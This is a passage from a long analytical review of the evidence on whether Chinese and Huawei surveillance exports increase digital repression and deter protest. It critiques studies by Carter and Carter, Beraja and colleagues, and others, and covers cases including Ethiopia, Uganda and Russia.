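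Carter and Carter tested Chinese finance because V-Dem's experts might see a large Chinese presence in a country and assume that repression had increased. If so, Chinese loans for any purpose should appear to raise repression. The article reports no evidence of this, but in its appendix table Chinese finance is associated with significant increases in monitoring and arrests in autocracies, about as large as those for Huawei, and development aid is associated with more shutdowns.

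The result may arise because the experts are biased, or because governments that are becoming more repressive turn to China for all kinds of support. The finance figures also come from the same AidData records as the Huawei projects and may include loans for some of them, in which case the test partly measures Huawei's effect again. Whatever the reason, this check does not show that Huawei's equipment has a distinct effect.

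Repression might rise simply because internet use grows and governments have more to control. Carter and Carter find no effect when they replace Huawei transfers with above-median internet use, and their estimates for filtering and shutdowns are precise enough to rule out effects as large as Huawei's. The results for broadband subscriptions are too imprecise to be very informative.

This is good evidence against one rival explanation, but it does not compare Huawei with other suppliers. We would also need to know what happened after governments bought similar networks from Ericsson or Nokia.

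Freedom House rates internet freedom on a 100-point scale, where lower scores mean less freedom. In autocracies, scores fell by 4.1 points (standard error 1.7) after a Huawei transfer of at least $250,000, mostly because violations of users' rights got worse. Limits on content, the component closest to filtering, did not get worse.

According to the article, overall scores improved in democracies. They improved by about 1.8 points at higher thresholds but fell by 3.2 points at the $250,000 threshold. I would not put much weight on either number because the sample has only about 300 country-years, and the models that show improvement require just one year of data before the transfer, which is very little for estimating how a country responds to worldwide trends.

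**Placebo tests.** Carter and Carter also hid some of the years just before each transfer from the model and checked whether it could predict repression in those years. If repression was already rising in a way the model missed, its predictions would be too low. They found no significant errors. A companion test checks whether the data can show that the errors are small, so a low *p*-value would be reassuring. The values run from 0.16 to 0.33, so the test cannot rule out errors large enough to matter. The appendix treats high *p*-values as reassuring in both tests, but they are reassuring only in the first.

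Carter and Carter checked for selection more directly in a 2022 working paper, an earlier version of the study restricted to Africa. They tested whether a rise in digital repression one year predicted a Huawei transfer the next, and found that it did not. This is evidence against governments increasing repression first and acquiring the technology later, but the test can't detect a government that does both in the same year. The African samples are also small, since only nine autocracies and five democracies received $1 million or more.

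The same working paper found essentially no effect on large-scale physical repression in either kind of regime. Carter and Carter expected this, since a government that can find and arrest individual critics has less need for violence against crowds. The global study, which tested whether better communications had stirred up protest and so provoked repression, found no effect on the number of protests either. That result also gives no sign that the equipment deterred people from protesting.

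The global study seems to have no published replication or critique. Its data are public, so an outside researcher could quickly add the direct test of regime differences.

### Courts, the press and civil society

If institutions are what protect democracies, the effect should be larger in democracies with weak ones. Carter and Carter test this by letting the effect of a Huawei transfer vary with five measures from V-Dem: freedom of association, the rule of law, legislative constraints on the executive, the quality of elections, and how safely journalists can work.

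For shutdowns and the rule of law, the estimates give:

effect of a transfer = 0.914 − 1.054 × rule-of-law score

The score runs from 0 to 1. A transfer raises shutdowns by about 0.39 in a democracy that scores 0.5, which is more than the average effect in autocracies, but has almost no effect (about −0.03) in one that scores 0.9. The pattern is very similar for freedom of association, with effects of 0.43 and 0.02.

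Carter and Carter conclude that civil society, courts and a free press offer the strongest protection. Legislatures seem to matter less. Monitoring and shutdowns still rise when legislative constraints are weak, but by much less than when courts are weak. The quality of elections has a clear effect only on filtering. We would expect roughly this pattern if the danger comes between elections, when a government can quietly misuse equipment it already has and voters have no immediate way to respond. In Costa Rica, for example, prosecutors raided the president's offices over a secret data unit.

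The article also says that weakly constrained democracies turn to shutdowns and monitoring more than to filtering and arrests. *Huawei and Global Authoritarianism*, a summary from Stanford's democracy research centre (CDDRL), goes further and says such democracies are unlikely to use Huawei to block websites. The article's tables do not really support this. Where freedom of association or the rule of law is weak, the estimated effect on filtering is almost the same as on shutdowns, while arrests mostly stay flat.

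The Stanford summary presents India as an important case because India shuts down the internet so often. But a government can order phone companies to cut off service regardless of who made their equipment, and the article does not trace any Indian shutdown to Huawei.

These results are a good reason to study institutions further, and Carter and Carter describe them as suggestions for future research. Countries with strong courts usually have a free press and active civil society too, and each model includes only one of the five measures, so it is hard to say which institutions protect against repression. The results are also somewhat circular, because a government that arrests journalists for their posts will score badly on both press freedom and digital repression, even if its equipment had nothing to do with the arrests. The models use the staggered estimator, and the equation includes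 controls for both permanent differences between countries and worldwide changes from year to year, but the tables list only the first. If the yearly controls are missing, the estimates could include some of the global growth in shutdowns.

### Mostly telephone networks

Carter and Carter's results provide little evidence about AI cameras. Communications projects make up about 90 percent of the transfers by value, and energy projects make up most of the rest. The largest transfer is a $300 million credit to Indonesia's state-owned telephone company. Some projects were surveillance systems, such as a 20-camera system promised to Kampala, which was worth slightly less than the median transfer of $1.2 million. But the records lack enough detail about each contract to estimate a separate effect for cameras.

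Carter and Carter use a contract's value as a rough guide to what it contains, reasoning that expensive contracts are more likely to include sophisticated equipment and help from Huawei staff. This seems reasonable on average, but it fails for Indonesia, where the most expensive contracts were for ordinary communications.

Internet shutdowns are the outcome with the best evidence, and they also need the least technology. A government only needs control over the network or the companies that run it. It does not need to identify anybody, and a shutdown makes online surveillance harder while it lasts. A finding that network equipment increases shutdowns is worrying, but we can't infer from it whether facial recognition makes police better at finding organisers.

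The data on transfers end in 2017, before many cities had live facial recognition. Newer systems could be more effective, and governments have had more time to learn to use the old ones.

Carter and Carter argue that secret contracts make their estimates a lower bound, because some buyers are wrongly counted as non-buyers, which narrows the measured gap between the two groups. But the selection effect pushes the estimates up, and nobody knows which error is larger.

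The records also leave out other Chinese suppliers, which matters especially in Ethiopia. Ethiopia signed an agreement with ZTE in 2006 that came with a $1.5 billion loan (Gagliardone 2020, *The Impact of Chinese Tech Provision on Civil Liberties in Africa*). That loan is worth nearly as much as all 153 Huawei projects in Carter and Carter's data. In 2012, ZTE and Huawei shared another $1.6 billion of work there. The Huawei records put Ethiopia's total far below Indonesia's $391 million, so they must miss much of the 2012 work unless Huawei's share was under a quarter. For Ethiopia, at least, the study probably gets both the date and the size of the purchase wrong.

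### Ethiopia and the other suppliers

Ethiopia is also the sceptics' favourite example. It received almost half of the $6.8 billion that China lent for communications in Africa between 2000 and 2016, so if Chinese networks make governments more authoritarian, the effect should be visible there.

Gagliardone argues that imports don't increase digital repression. After Abiy Ahmed became prime minister in 2018, Ethiopia's government released political prisoners, unblocked websites and let exiled journalists return, while the country's Chinese-built network remained in place. Between 2018 and 2020, Ethiopia's Freedom House score rose from 12 to 24 out of 100.

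This is good evidence that Chinese equipment doesn't lock a country into repression, but much weaker evidence that the equipment has no effect. Mass protests had forced out the previous prime minister, and a change that big could easily hide a moderate effect of the network. Carter and Carter's estimates are averages, so a rise of 8 to 19 percent of the gap between regimes is compatible with some buyers becoming freer. The government also kept control of the internet, and in February 2020 it passed a law that allows jail terms for people whose posts stir up unrest.

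Gagliardone's account of where Ethiopia got its surveillance abilities is harder to rebut. The US National Security Agency began training Ethiopian intelligence officers to intercept communications in 2002, four years before the ZTE agreement. Ethiopia later bought spyware from a firm based first in Britain and then in Germany, and from the Italian company Hacking Team, and used it against journalists and opposition leaders abroad. An Ethiopian agent could have had American training and used European software to collect data from a Chinese network. Clingendael, a Dutch research institute, similarly reports that after the disappointing 2005 election, Ethiopia's elites looked to China for a political model and to the United States for high-tech surveillance.

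Van der Lugt (2021) examined whether Chinese technology increased the Ethiopian government's control over its citizens. The study used process tracing, which breaks a causal claim into steps and looks for evidence of each one. If the technology did increase control because of something particular to China, we might expect to find Chinese instructors teaching surveillance, Ethiopian officials asking China specifically for surveillance tools, or other countries refusing to sell them.

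Van der Lugt found little or no evidence for any of these steps, according to ICTworks' *Is China Exporting Digital Authoritarianism to Developing Countries?* (2023), an extract from a literature review by researchers in Manchester. Ethiopia's government chose its own technology and suppliers, and the results would probably have been similar without Chinese equipment. The review adds that a lack of evidence does not prove these things never happened, especially when governments keep the subject secret.

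The Ethiopian research and the statistical study can both be right because they make different comparisons. Carter and Carter compare countries that received Huawei equipment with countries that did not. Van der Lugt considers what Ethiopia would have done without Chinese suppliers but with other suppliers still available. If another firm would have sold Ethiopia the same network, the equipment could increase repression even though Huawei's decision to sell it made no difference.

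However, another firm might not have supplied Ethiopia's telephone network. A poor government can afford to buy spyware from whoever offers it, but not a national telephone network. Huawei's equipment costs up to 30 percent less than its competitors', and Chinese lenders provided more than $3 billion for Ethiopia's network. Without that money, Ethiopia might have built a smaller network or built it years later, leaving the government with less to monitor and its critics with fewer ways to organise.

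## Whether facial recognition reduces protest

Carter and Carter found no change in the number of protests after countries received Huawei equipment, but most of that equipment was for telephone networks. The best evidence on facial recognition comes from China, where the police buy a great deal of the software and the government publishes many of the contracts. This evidence suggests the software reduces unrest somewhat, mainly in tense periods and where there are also many cameras. The size of the reduction is uncertain, and there seems to be no comparable estimate for any country that imports the technology.

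### How a small change can stop a protest

Protests are hard to predict because each person's decision to join depends on what others do. The sociologist Mark Granovetter modeled this by giving each person a threshold, the number of others who must already be protesting before that person joins. Suppose 100 people have thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 goes out alone, which is enough for the person with threshold 1 to join. Those two are enough for the person with threshold 2, and so on until all 100 are protesting.

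If the police preemptively arrest the person with threshold 1, the first protester stays alone, because the next person won't join until two people are protesting. Arresting the person with threshold 50 instead would still leave a protest of 50. A government therefore gains far more from finding the people who would join early than from finding typical participants.

Fear of cameras can prevent a protest without any arrests by raising people's thresholds. If each of the 100 people needs to see one more person protesting before joining, nobody is willing to go first and nobody protests, although they are all almost as willing as before.

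Real movements are usually harder to stop than this. Suppose there are 200 people, two at each threshold, and the police have a 20 percent chance of catching each person beforehand. The protest then stalls only about 6 percent of the time, because someone else can usually take a missing person's place. With one person at each threshold, the same police would keep the crowd below ten about 89 percent of the time. The effect of the same software could therefore vary widely between movements.

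Some experimental evidence supports the idea that people's willingness to protest depends on whether they expect others to join. In Xu (2023), *The Unintrusive Nature of Digital Surveillance and Its Social Consequences*, more than 500 students at two Chinese universities read about digital surveillance, surveillance by human agents or no surveillance, in connection with a campus issue. Reading about either kind of surveillance made students less willing to protest and made them expect fewer others to join.

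Xu attributes the drop in willingness to those lower expectations. This inference is less secure than the rest, because Xu randomly assigned what students read but not what they believed about each other. The experiment also measured intentions, which are easier to change than behaviour.

### When surveillance provokes people

Repression can also lower thresholds. In the first example, suppose the arrest of the person with threshold 1 angers everyone else enough to lower their thresholds by one. The remaining 99 people now have thresholds from 0 to 98, and all of them protest.

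Secret police surveillance may have increased protest in communist Poland. *Does State Repression Spark Protests?* finds that communities exposed to secret police officers organised more protests but engaged in less sabotage. Secret police might go where people are already restless, so the study estimates their effect using the placement of Catholic priests who spied for the regime, which it treats as unrelated to local conditions. Hager and Krakowski (2024) later corrected three errors in their study.

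Cameras may provoke less anger than informers. In Xu's experiment, surveillance by human agents made students trust other people less and see the regime as less legitimate. Digital surveillance had only a small effect on trust and no clear effect on perceived legitimacy.

*When Does Surveillance Trigger Resistance?* (Chen and Zhan, 2025) reports two experiments with over 2,000 Chinese internet users in total. Most accepted cameras in public places and housing complexes, but support was much lower for monitoring of smartphones. Telling people that the state uses surveillance to monitor the population or repress dissidents reduced support for every kind of surveillance in the study. Disapproving in a survey is a much smaller step than protesting, but the result suggests a dilemma for governments. Cameras deter protesters only if people know that the police use them against protesters, and knowing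 this also makes people object to the cameras.

### Police purchases after unrest

*AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) is the main study of facial recognition and unrest, by the same economists whose trade data covers 1,636 deals. It matched nearly three million Chinese government contracts from 2013 to 2019 with a list of 7,837 facial recognition firms, and identified 28,023 contracts with the police and other security bodies. One city police department in Heilongjiang province ordered a system that had to cover at least 30 million people.

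For unrest, the researchers used 9,267 events in China between 2014 and 2020 from GDELT, the same news database as in their trade study. Only about a quarter of the unrest consisted of protests. The rest was demands, such as for aid or a change of policy, and threats, such as to boycott something. The number of events is also unclear, because the summary table gives an average of 2.4 events per quarter in each prefecture (the level of government below the province). That implies about 19,800 events in total, and the article's main text does not explain the difference.

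Police bought more facial recognition after unrest. When a prefecture had about 18 more unrest events than usual in a quarter (one standard deviation), its police signed roughly 0.7 more contracts in the next quarter, compared with an average of 1.7. Purchases were only slightly higher just before the unrest, so the police seem to have been reacting to it. They also bought more high-resolution cameras. A year after buying the software, they hired fewer officers and put a larger share of their recruits in desk jobs.

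Unrest mostly subsides on its own, so simple before-and-after comparisons can't show whether facial recognition reduces it. Beraja and colleagues estimate a correlation of 0.30 between unrest in one quarter and the next. A prefecture with ten more events than usual in one quarter would therefore average only about three more than usual in the next. Police who buy facial recognition after a bad quarter will usually see a calmer one, even if the technology has no effect.

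### Using the weather to isolate the effect

To get around this, Beraja and colleagues needed a cause of unrest unrelated to what the police owned. They used the weather, which can cause hardship and affects how easily people and police can turn out. They combined 18 measures, such as thunder, rain and visibility, with each other and with whether there was unrest elsewhere in China on the same day. They then used a statistical procedure called LASSO to select the combinations that best predicted local unrest. The best predictor was thunder on a day with unrest elsewhere, while weather by itself predicted little.

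They first used these predictions to test whether unrest causes purchases. Unrest predicted from the weather was also followed by more police contracts, and the estimate was nearly twice as large as in the simple comparison (0.38 standard deviations instead of 0.20).

They then tested whether the same weather produced less unrest where the police already had more facial recognition:

*unrest* = *b*₁ × *AI* + *b*₂ × *weather* + *b*₃ × (*weather* × *AI*) + controls + error

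*AI* is the total police facial recognition contracts up to the previous quarter, and *weather* is the amount of unrest predicted from the weather. Both are measured in standard deviations from the average. The controls remove permanent differences between prefectures and changes that affect all of China in a given quarter.

The estimates are 0.918 for *b*₂ and −0.227 for *b*₃, so the effect of the weather on unrest is 0.918 − 0.227 × *AI*. Weather one standard deviation more favourable to unrest leads to about 17 extra events where the police have an average amount of facial recognition, and about 13, a quarter fewer, where they have one standard deviation more.

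| What the prefecture had more of | Change in the effect of weather on unrest | Standard error | As a share of the effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Police facial recognition | −0.227 | 0.115 | −25% |
| Police facial recognition combined with cameras | −0.569 | 0.228 | −62% |
| Facial recognition bought by other public bodies | −0.044 | 0.030 | −5% |
| Unrest in the previous quarter | −0.011 | 0.019 | −1% |

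The combination with cameras has the largest effect. Cameras alone did not reduce unrest.

### A quarter of what?

The one-quarter reduction applies to the additional unrest that comes with favourable weather, not to protest overall. In average weather, one standard deviation more facial recognition went with only about 0.15 fewer events per quarter, or 6 percent of the average. With all the controls included, that difference was indistinguishable from zero.

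The true overall effect could be larger. Troubled prefectures buy more of the software, so comparing average levels of unrest tends to hide any reduction it causes. Prefectures with a lot of both cameras and software had more unrest in average weather, probably because the most troubled places buy both. Beraja and colleagues therefore rely on the weather, which gives them reasonable evidence that the software dampens unrest in tense periods, but little evidence about how much unrest it prevents in total.

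The main estimate is also only just statistically significant. Its standard error is about half its size, though the estimate gets slightly stronger with more controls. It is not clearly different from the estimate for non-police purchases. A rough test of the difference, treating the two estimates as independent, gives a *z* of about 1.5, below the usual threshold of 2. Unrest is very unevenly spread, with a standard deviation nearly eight times its average, so a few turbulent prefectures may account for much of the result.

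### What the weather can and cannot rule out

A thunderstorm this week could not have caused the police to buy software last year. The weather design therefore accounts well for the possibility that current unrest led to the purchases, and for the tendency of unrest to subside after a spike.

Only the weather is random in this design. The police chose how much facial recognition to buy, and those who bought a lot may also have recruited more informers, paid off more complainants or put more pressure on local journalists. Any of these could weaken the link between weather and unrest. Beraja and colleagues checked several such explanations, including police hiring and local leaders' chances of promotion, and the result held, but they had no measure of informers.

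Another problem is that police stocks of facial recognition grew throughout the period. If the link between weather and unrest weakened across China for some other reason, such as tighter national control of the press, this could look like an effect of facial recognition. The regressions in the main tables do not let the effect of the weather change over time. Purchases by hospitals, banks and schools also grew during these years without a clear effect on unrest, which is some evidence against this alternative explanation.

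We also can't tell from this design whether people stayed at home out of fear or because the police reached the organisers first. Beraja and colleagues write that facial recognition provides part of China's coercive capacity, but that they do not think China's political stability rests mainly on AI.

### From police contracts to exports

The second half of *AI-tocracy* is about how police contracts affect the companies that win them. When a firm won its first police contract in a prefecture with above-median unrest, it produced about ten more software products over the next two years, an increase of nearly half. Around five of them were for commercial customers. Police contracts bring in money and, just as importantly, give firms access to large amounts of government data they can use to develop other products.

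Beraja and colleagues describe a loop in which unrest leads the police to buy facial recognition, the purchases help firms improve it, and the better software helps the regime control unrest. Firms may also sell the improved products abroad, including to foreign governments. Among firms whose first contract was with a public body in a prefecture with unrest, those hired by the police were 3 to 4 percentage points more likely to start exporting than those hired by another public body.

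The export step is the weakest part of the loop. Only 1 percent of the firms with such police contracts exported anything between 2014 and 2021, so an increase of 3 to 4 points cannot describe a typical firm. The regression gives more weight to firms with many subsidiaries, which probably explains the mismatch. Chinese policing has probably helped some large suppliers develop products for export, but this does not show whether foreign police can get the same results with them.

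### Counting cameras in street images

A newer study, *Limited Deterrence, Strong Preemption*, presented at a conference in August 2026, measures cameras directly instead of counting contracts. It uses software to find cameras in 8.2 million street images from 577,637 locations in China, then links them to 136,330 protests and to records of which cities bought facial recognition. A team including Goel (2021) had used this approach on 1.6 million images, mostly from American cities. In that study, people checked the cameras the software found, and the team corrected for those it missed.

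Cities with more facial recognition capacity had fewer protests, and the difference was largest where cameras were densest. Camera density alone was not reliably related to the number of protests in a city. But protests were less common within about 200 metres of the most heavily monitored spots, and some appeared to have moved to places 200 to 400 metres away. There was no effect beyond 400 metres.

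This fits *AI-tocracy* well, since both studies find that cameras do little without software to identify people. It also suggests that visible cameras mostly lead protesters to move a block or two away. That may be enough for a government that wants to keep a crowd out of one square, though the most heavily monitored squares probably also have the most police.

The study interprets the city-wide result as preemption. That is plausible, but facial recognition can also deter protesters. People anywhere in the city who know the police can identify them may stay home, whether or not they can see a camera. Fewer protests in a city are consistent with both explanations, and distinguishing between them would require records of police visits or arrests before planned protests.

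The conference abstract describes associations and gives no effect sizes, and the selection effect could bias a simple comparison between cities in either direction.

Some newer products are meant to detect protests in their first minutes. Radio Free Asia's *In China, AI cameras alert police when a banner is unfurled* describes software of this kind from the camera maker Dahua. In the threshold model, such an alert would let the police remove the person with threshold 0 before anybody else had seen the banner. The software needs no face database, so it might be easier to export than facial recognition. There is no evidence yet of how well it works.

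### Fewer protests or fewer reports

Studies of this kind count recorded protests, and surveillance can reduce how many protests are recorded as well as how many take place. Suppose a city has 100 protests a year and half of them get into the news. After cameras go up, there are still 100 protests, but witnesses are more afraid to post videos or talk to reporters, so only 38 get into the news. Recorded protests fall by 24 percent even though the actual number has not changed.

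To address this problem, Beraja and colleagues cite research finding that Chinese censors generally do not censor reports of local unrest, and they report that their event counts are close to those from Radio Free Asia. They also find similar results for protests, demands and threats, though censors presumably consider some of these more sensitive than others.

These checks make it less likely that censorship explains the result, but they don't rule it out. Two sources can agree on the total and both miss reports from the cities with the most surveillance. The street-image study has about 15 times as many events as *AI-tocracy*, even though it counts only protests. The studies may cover different years, but the gap suggests that GDELT misses most Chinese protests. If it misses more of them where the police have more facial recognition, the estimated effect is too large.

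### Fear outside China

Research in other countries mostly concerns chilling effects, in which people avoid lawful speech or action because they fear the consequences of being watched. *'I started seeing shadows everywhere'* (Stevens, Fussey and colleagues, 2023) explains that these effects are hard to measure because researchers have to show that someone would have gone to a protest but was deterred by surveillance.

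*Digital Surveillance and Self-Censorship in Autocracies* (Karpa, 2026) provides partial evidence from an online survey experiment with 5,025 people in Kazakhstan, which has imported surveillance technology. Reminding some respondents that the government could access their online activity made them 3.3 percentage points less likely to answer politically sensitive questions. The effect was 6.1 points among people who followed foreign media and 0.9 points among those who did not. Assuring people that encryption protected their answers made no detectable difference.

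A few lines of text were enough to produce the 3-point effect in people who already live with internet surveillance. The effect doesn't measure how many of them were already keeping quiet. The difference between the groups may matter more. If well-informed people are the most cautious and also the most likely to organise a protest, surveillance could discourage the people on whom the early steps of the threshold model depend. However, the experiment tested how people answer questions online and did not involve cameras.

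*The Chilling Effects of Surveillance and Human Rights* (Murray, Fussey and colleagues, 2023) provides more direct evidence on protest. It draws on interviews with 32 people in Uganda and 12 in Zimbabwe, including opposition members, journalists and human rights defenders. A Zimbabwean activist described replacing big demonstrations with small ones among trusted friends, because a larger group might expose the organisers. A Ugandan said people could no longer organise by phone because they assumed the state was listening. Others had stopped associating with politically active people or had started to "talk in parables" on television.

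These accounts show how surveillance can shrink a movement without any arrests at protests. They can't show how common this is, because the researchers deliberately chose people who had experienced surveillance or strongly suspected it. They also don't separate the effect of technology from other causes. Interviewees blamed suspected informers for much of the lost trust, and those in Zimbabwe also feared torture and disappearance. Cameras might add little to that fear, or they might make the threat much more believable.

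The clearest evidence that police use facial recognition both to punish protesters and to preempt protests comes from Russia. Monitors counted at least 454 people whom police detained in 2021 some time after a protest, 363 of them in connection with a single rally for the opposition leader Alexei Navalny (Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty, 2022). The monitors attributed the rise in such detentions to facial recognition and the monitoring of social networks.

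After the invasion of Ukraine in 2022, Russian police began stopping people before protests, according to *Facial recognition is helping Putin curb dissent*, a Reuters investigation carried by The Anglo-Celt. Masri, who reported it, describes a bank employee whom officers stopped in a Moscow metro station on his way to an anti-war protest. They told him that the metro's facial recognition system had flagged him for his activism.

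This is good evidence of political use, but nobody seems to have estimated how many protests facial recognition prevented. Russia introduced harsh penalties for anti-war speech at around the same time, and those alone could have kept many people at home. In *Case of Glukhin v. Russia*, the European Court of Human Rights found that using facial recognition to identify and arrest peaceful protesters can have a chilling effect, but this is a legal judgment about a risk and does not measure how many people stayed away. Russia is also an unusual case for a study of imports, because its own companies are among the world's leading makers of facial recognition.

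*Strategic Analysis of Dissent and Self-Censorship* (2025), a theoretical paper, models people who weigh the wish to speak against the risk of punishment. It predicts that Russians will censor themselves more than Chinese people do, arguing that Russia's newer equipment monitors internet traffic more deeply than China's. The prediction assumes that the two countries are otherwise alike, but they plainly differ in other ways.

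### What importers lack

Besides cameras and software, Chinese police can draw on very large databases of faces, as the Heilongjiang contract suggests, and Chinese law requires companies to share data with the authorities. Police in one southern Chinese city told Chen and Zhan that phone location was their favourite surveillance tool, because it was accurate and they needed only the city's permission to use it. If the effect in *AI-tocracy* comes partly from combining faces with data like this, a country that buys only the cameras should see a smaller effect.

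China also has a ruling party with members throughout society. The Diplomat's *The Sentinel State* (2024) argues that Chinese surveillance is formidable because it combines this organisation with the technology. Hardware alone will not give other autocracies the same abilities, it argues, though they should still see a substantial improvement.

These gaps probably weaken preemption most, because the police have to find particular people in time. In the example with two people at each threshold, a 20 percent chance of catching each person was already too low to stop most protests.

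Deterrence may carry over better, because just announcing the cameras can frighten people. The fear should fade if people protest without consequences, unless the police make a few visible arrests and let everyone assume the cameras were used to identify those arrested.

Weaker censorship also works against the importing government. Where newspapers and social media report protests freely, people quickly learn that others are already in the street, which they need to know to decide whether to join. Researchers would get more reliable protest counts too, so an importing country with a fairly free press would be a better place than China to measure facial recognition's effect on protest.

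An importing government can fill some of these gaps with people. Stevens and colleagues note that surveillance labour is cheap in much of the global south, and that in Zimbabwe informers and digital monitoring work together. Informers can name people whom cameras fail to identify. But human surveillance did the most damage to the regime's legitimacy in Xu's experiment, and it seems to have provoked protests in Poland.

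## Governments that used imported systems against opponents

In November 2020, Uganda's police said they were using facial recognition to find people who had taken part in protests. It is unclear whether police in Cameroon have ever used their cameras against an opponent. Uganda, Serbia and Iran have all imported surveillance equipment and punished protesters, but it is harder to show that the equipment found people whom informers, press photographs or roadblocks would have missed.

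A court record would be the best evidence, because a defence lawyer can challenge the police's account of how they identified someone. A genuine leaked document is also good evidence, since its author was not trying to impress the public. Official statements need more care, because police may exaggerate what their cameras can do to frighten protesters, or play it down if they fear a lawsuit. Victims can describe what happened to them but rarely know how the police found them. In many claims about these countries, the cameras' role is only inferred from the fact that the government has cameras and arrested protesters.

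### What Uganda bought

Yoweri Museveni has been president of Uganda since 1986. In 2018, after gunmen on motorcycles killed several prominent people, he announced a security plan, and the state has steadily expanded its surveillance since then, according to Human Rights Watch's *Uganda* (2023). In 2019 the government bought a $126 million camera system from Huawei. Reuters' *Uganda spends US$126 million on surveillance system with facial recognition from Huawei* reported at the time that the police promised less violent crime and that opposition leaders feared the police would use the footage against demonstrators.

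The Daily Monitor reported that Uganda's parliament approved a $104 million loan for the network. The loan came from Standard Chartered, a British bank, and so departed from the usual Chinese financing pattern. Unlike legislators in Mauritius, Uganda's legislators had a say before the government borrowed the money.

The counts of installed cameras are unusually close. The Daily Monitor reports 5,679, with 3,233 in and around Kampala, the capital, and 2,446 elsewhere. Sanyu FM's *Museveni Orders Probe In CCTV Payment Scandal* gives 5,709.

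It is much less clear how many of these cameras recognise faces. Privacy International's *Huawei infiltration in Uganda* reported that the police expected only 20 facial recognition cameras in the second phase, less than 1 percent of the cameras they installed in that phase. The campaign group Unwanted Witness counts 1,800 cameras capable of facial recognition in the Kampala project, according to Kisakye. Both figures could be right, since they cover different phases and a camera can have facial recognition without anyone turning that feature on. The police can also run facial recognition on recordings from ordinary cameras.

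Privacy International reported that Uganda had 522 operators watching cameras from 83 monitoring centres in the Kampala area. That is about six cameras per operator, or about 19 for each one on duty if they work in three equal shifts, so the police could plausibly review a lot of footage after a protest.

### Whether the Ugandan cameras worked

The network has had faults for years. In March 2022 the police admitted that 450 cameras were not working but blamed road works, according to Matooke Republic's *Police explain why 450 CCTV cameras are non-functional* (2022). Parliament later learned that repairs would cost 187 billion shillings, or about $50 million at the exchange rate of the original loan. The chair of the responsible committee complained that the police could not produce pictures of the people who had killed a police officer near a camera.

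A source told the Daily Monitor that footage went missing because the Kampala cameras lacked the planned memory cards and so kept no recordings when the power or the network failed. One police region had more than 600 kilometres of optical fibre and only one network technician.

Two ministers gave members of parliament a more favourable account in October 2026, according to *Ministers Katumba, Otafiire applaud Police CCTVs in crime fight* (Kimathi, 2026). Katumba Wamala, whose daughter died when gunmen fired 56 bullets at his car in 2021, said that footage had helped to trace the men now on trial for the attack. Kahinda Otafiire, a former minister in charge of the police, said that the Huawei cameras worked, although some were out of order. He had an interest in saying so, but in the same hearing he called another of the government's surveillance systems "useless".

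Corruption may be one reason for the poor upkeep. In May 2026 Museveni wrote that officials had demanded kickbacks before they would pay the Ugandan firm that maintains the cameras, according to Sanyu FM. He added that the firm had taken over the work after the United States and the European Union imposed sanctions on Huawei. He sent three officials on forced leave, but in November he kept the most senior of them in his post, allAfrica's *Uganda* (2026) reported.

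The system therefore works some of the time and in some places. It can identify some protesters in central Kampala, but it falls far short of the nationwide tracking that critics often describe.

### Huawei staff and Bobi Wine's messages

The best-known story about Huawei in Uganda does not involve cameras. In 2018 Robert Kyagulanyi, a pop star and member of parliament better known as Bobi Wine, returned from Washington with American backing for his opposition movement. Uganda's cyber-surveillance unit had orders to intercept his encrypted messages. The Wall Street Journal (2019) reported what happened next, relying on senior security officials and internal police documents:

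1. Six intelligence officers spent days trying to get into Wine's WhatsApp and Skype with spyware, and failed.
2. They asked for help from Huawei employees who worked in the same offices at police headquarters.
3. The Huawei technicians "worked for two days and helped us puncture through", a senior officer said.
4. The unit read a WhatsApp group that Wine shared with his circle.
5. The authorities stopped the street rallies he was planning and arrested him and dozens of supporters.

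If this account is right, it is a clear case of preemption, because the police learned about the rallies in advance and stopped them.

Huawei rejected the story, saying that an internal investigation had cleared its employees and that it had "neither the contracts, nor the capabilities" for such work. Uganda's government confirmed that Huawei technicians were working with its police and intelligence agencies but denied targeting Wine. DW's *Huawei, Africa and the global reach of surveillance tech* (2019) also reported denials from Uganda and from Zambia, where the newspaper had described a similar case.

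The Journal's account seems more credible than the denials. The officers had little to gain from admitting that they had needed foreign help, and the government's own statement says Huawei staff were alongside them. The documents are harder to assess. They name the engineers, but the article does not make clear whether the documents describe the break-in or only show that the engineers worked with the unit.

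The Journal found that some Huawei employees on site helped a customer. It found no evidence that Huawei's executives in China knew about the operation, that anyone was spying for Beijing, or that a particular feature of Huawei's network made the break-in possible. People often cite the story as evidence of a Chinese state policy, which goes well beyond these findings.

The help probably made a difference to the hacking, since the police's own efforts had failed for days, but they might have stopped the rallies without it. An informer in the group or one seized phone could have revealed the same messages. Uganda also had other suppliers. Before the 2016 election, it had bought surveillance technology from the British firm Gamma Group, according to Yahoo's *Uganda is using Huawei’s facial recognition tech to crack down on dissent* (2020), republished from the news site Quartz Africa.

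### After the November 2020 protests

On 18 November 2020 police arrested Wine, by then a presidential candidate, and accused him of breaking Covid-19 rules at a campaign event. Protests and riots followed for two days. Museveni later confirmed that 54 people had died and defended the use of live ammunition, according to Daily Monitor's *3 years on, still no closure for Nov protests victims’ families*.

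The police then searched for participants. Their spokesman, Fred Enanga, said they had arrested 836 suspects and charged 362 of them. He added that detectives were using public and private cameras, number-plate readers and facial recognition to identify "protesters and looters", as quoted in New Vision's *Over 800 held as police intensifies hunt for rioters*. This official statement is good evidence that the police used facial recognition after a political protest, but it does not show how many of the arrests depended on it.

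The Observer's *Huawei on the spot for tracking Bobi Wine protesters* (2020) stated, without giving evidence, that police had arrested more than 1,000 people after tracking them with Huawei's facial recognition. The Quartz article made the more cautious claim that the cameras helped find "some of" the 836.

The most specific figure is far lower. The Independent's *Forty captured on CCTV cameras arrested for attacks on police officers* reported that camera footage had helped security forces make about 40 of the at least 577 arrests they had made by then, or about 7 percent. If police would have found none of those 40 people without the footage, the cameras raised the total from about 537 to 577. The final number may be higher, because the figure dates from the first days and covers people suspected of attacking officers. It also counts footage of any kind, so facial recognition may have contributed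 to only some of these arrests.

The police described how they arrested one of two men who had allegedly attacked a senior policewoman with a hammer while she was clearing a roadblock. The man went back to work the day after the attack. According to a police spokesman quoted in Daily Monitor's *How police tracked man with a hammer*, officers had already analysed the footage and were waiting for a match, and "the system detected him". After a day in custody, he agreed to lead officers to the second man's home.

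Ordinary detective work might well have found the first man within days, although the case sounds like live facial recognition working as its sellers promise. Mobile-phone video of the attack was already circulating widely on social media, and the man had returned to a workplace where people presumably knew him. The police found the second man through the first, which requires no technology. The newspapers also disagree about the facts. The Independent names the first man as the one with the hammer, while the Monitor reports that the second man confessed to the attack.

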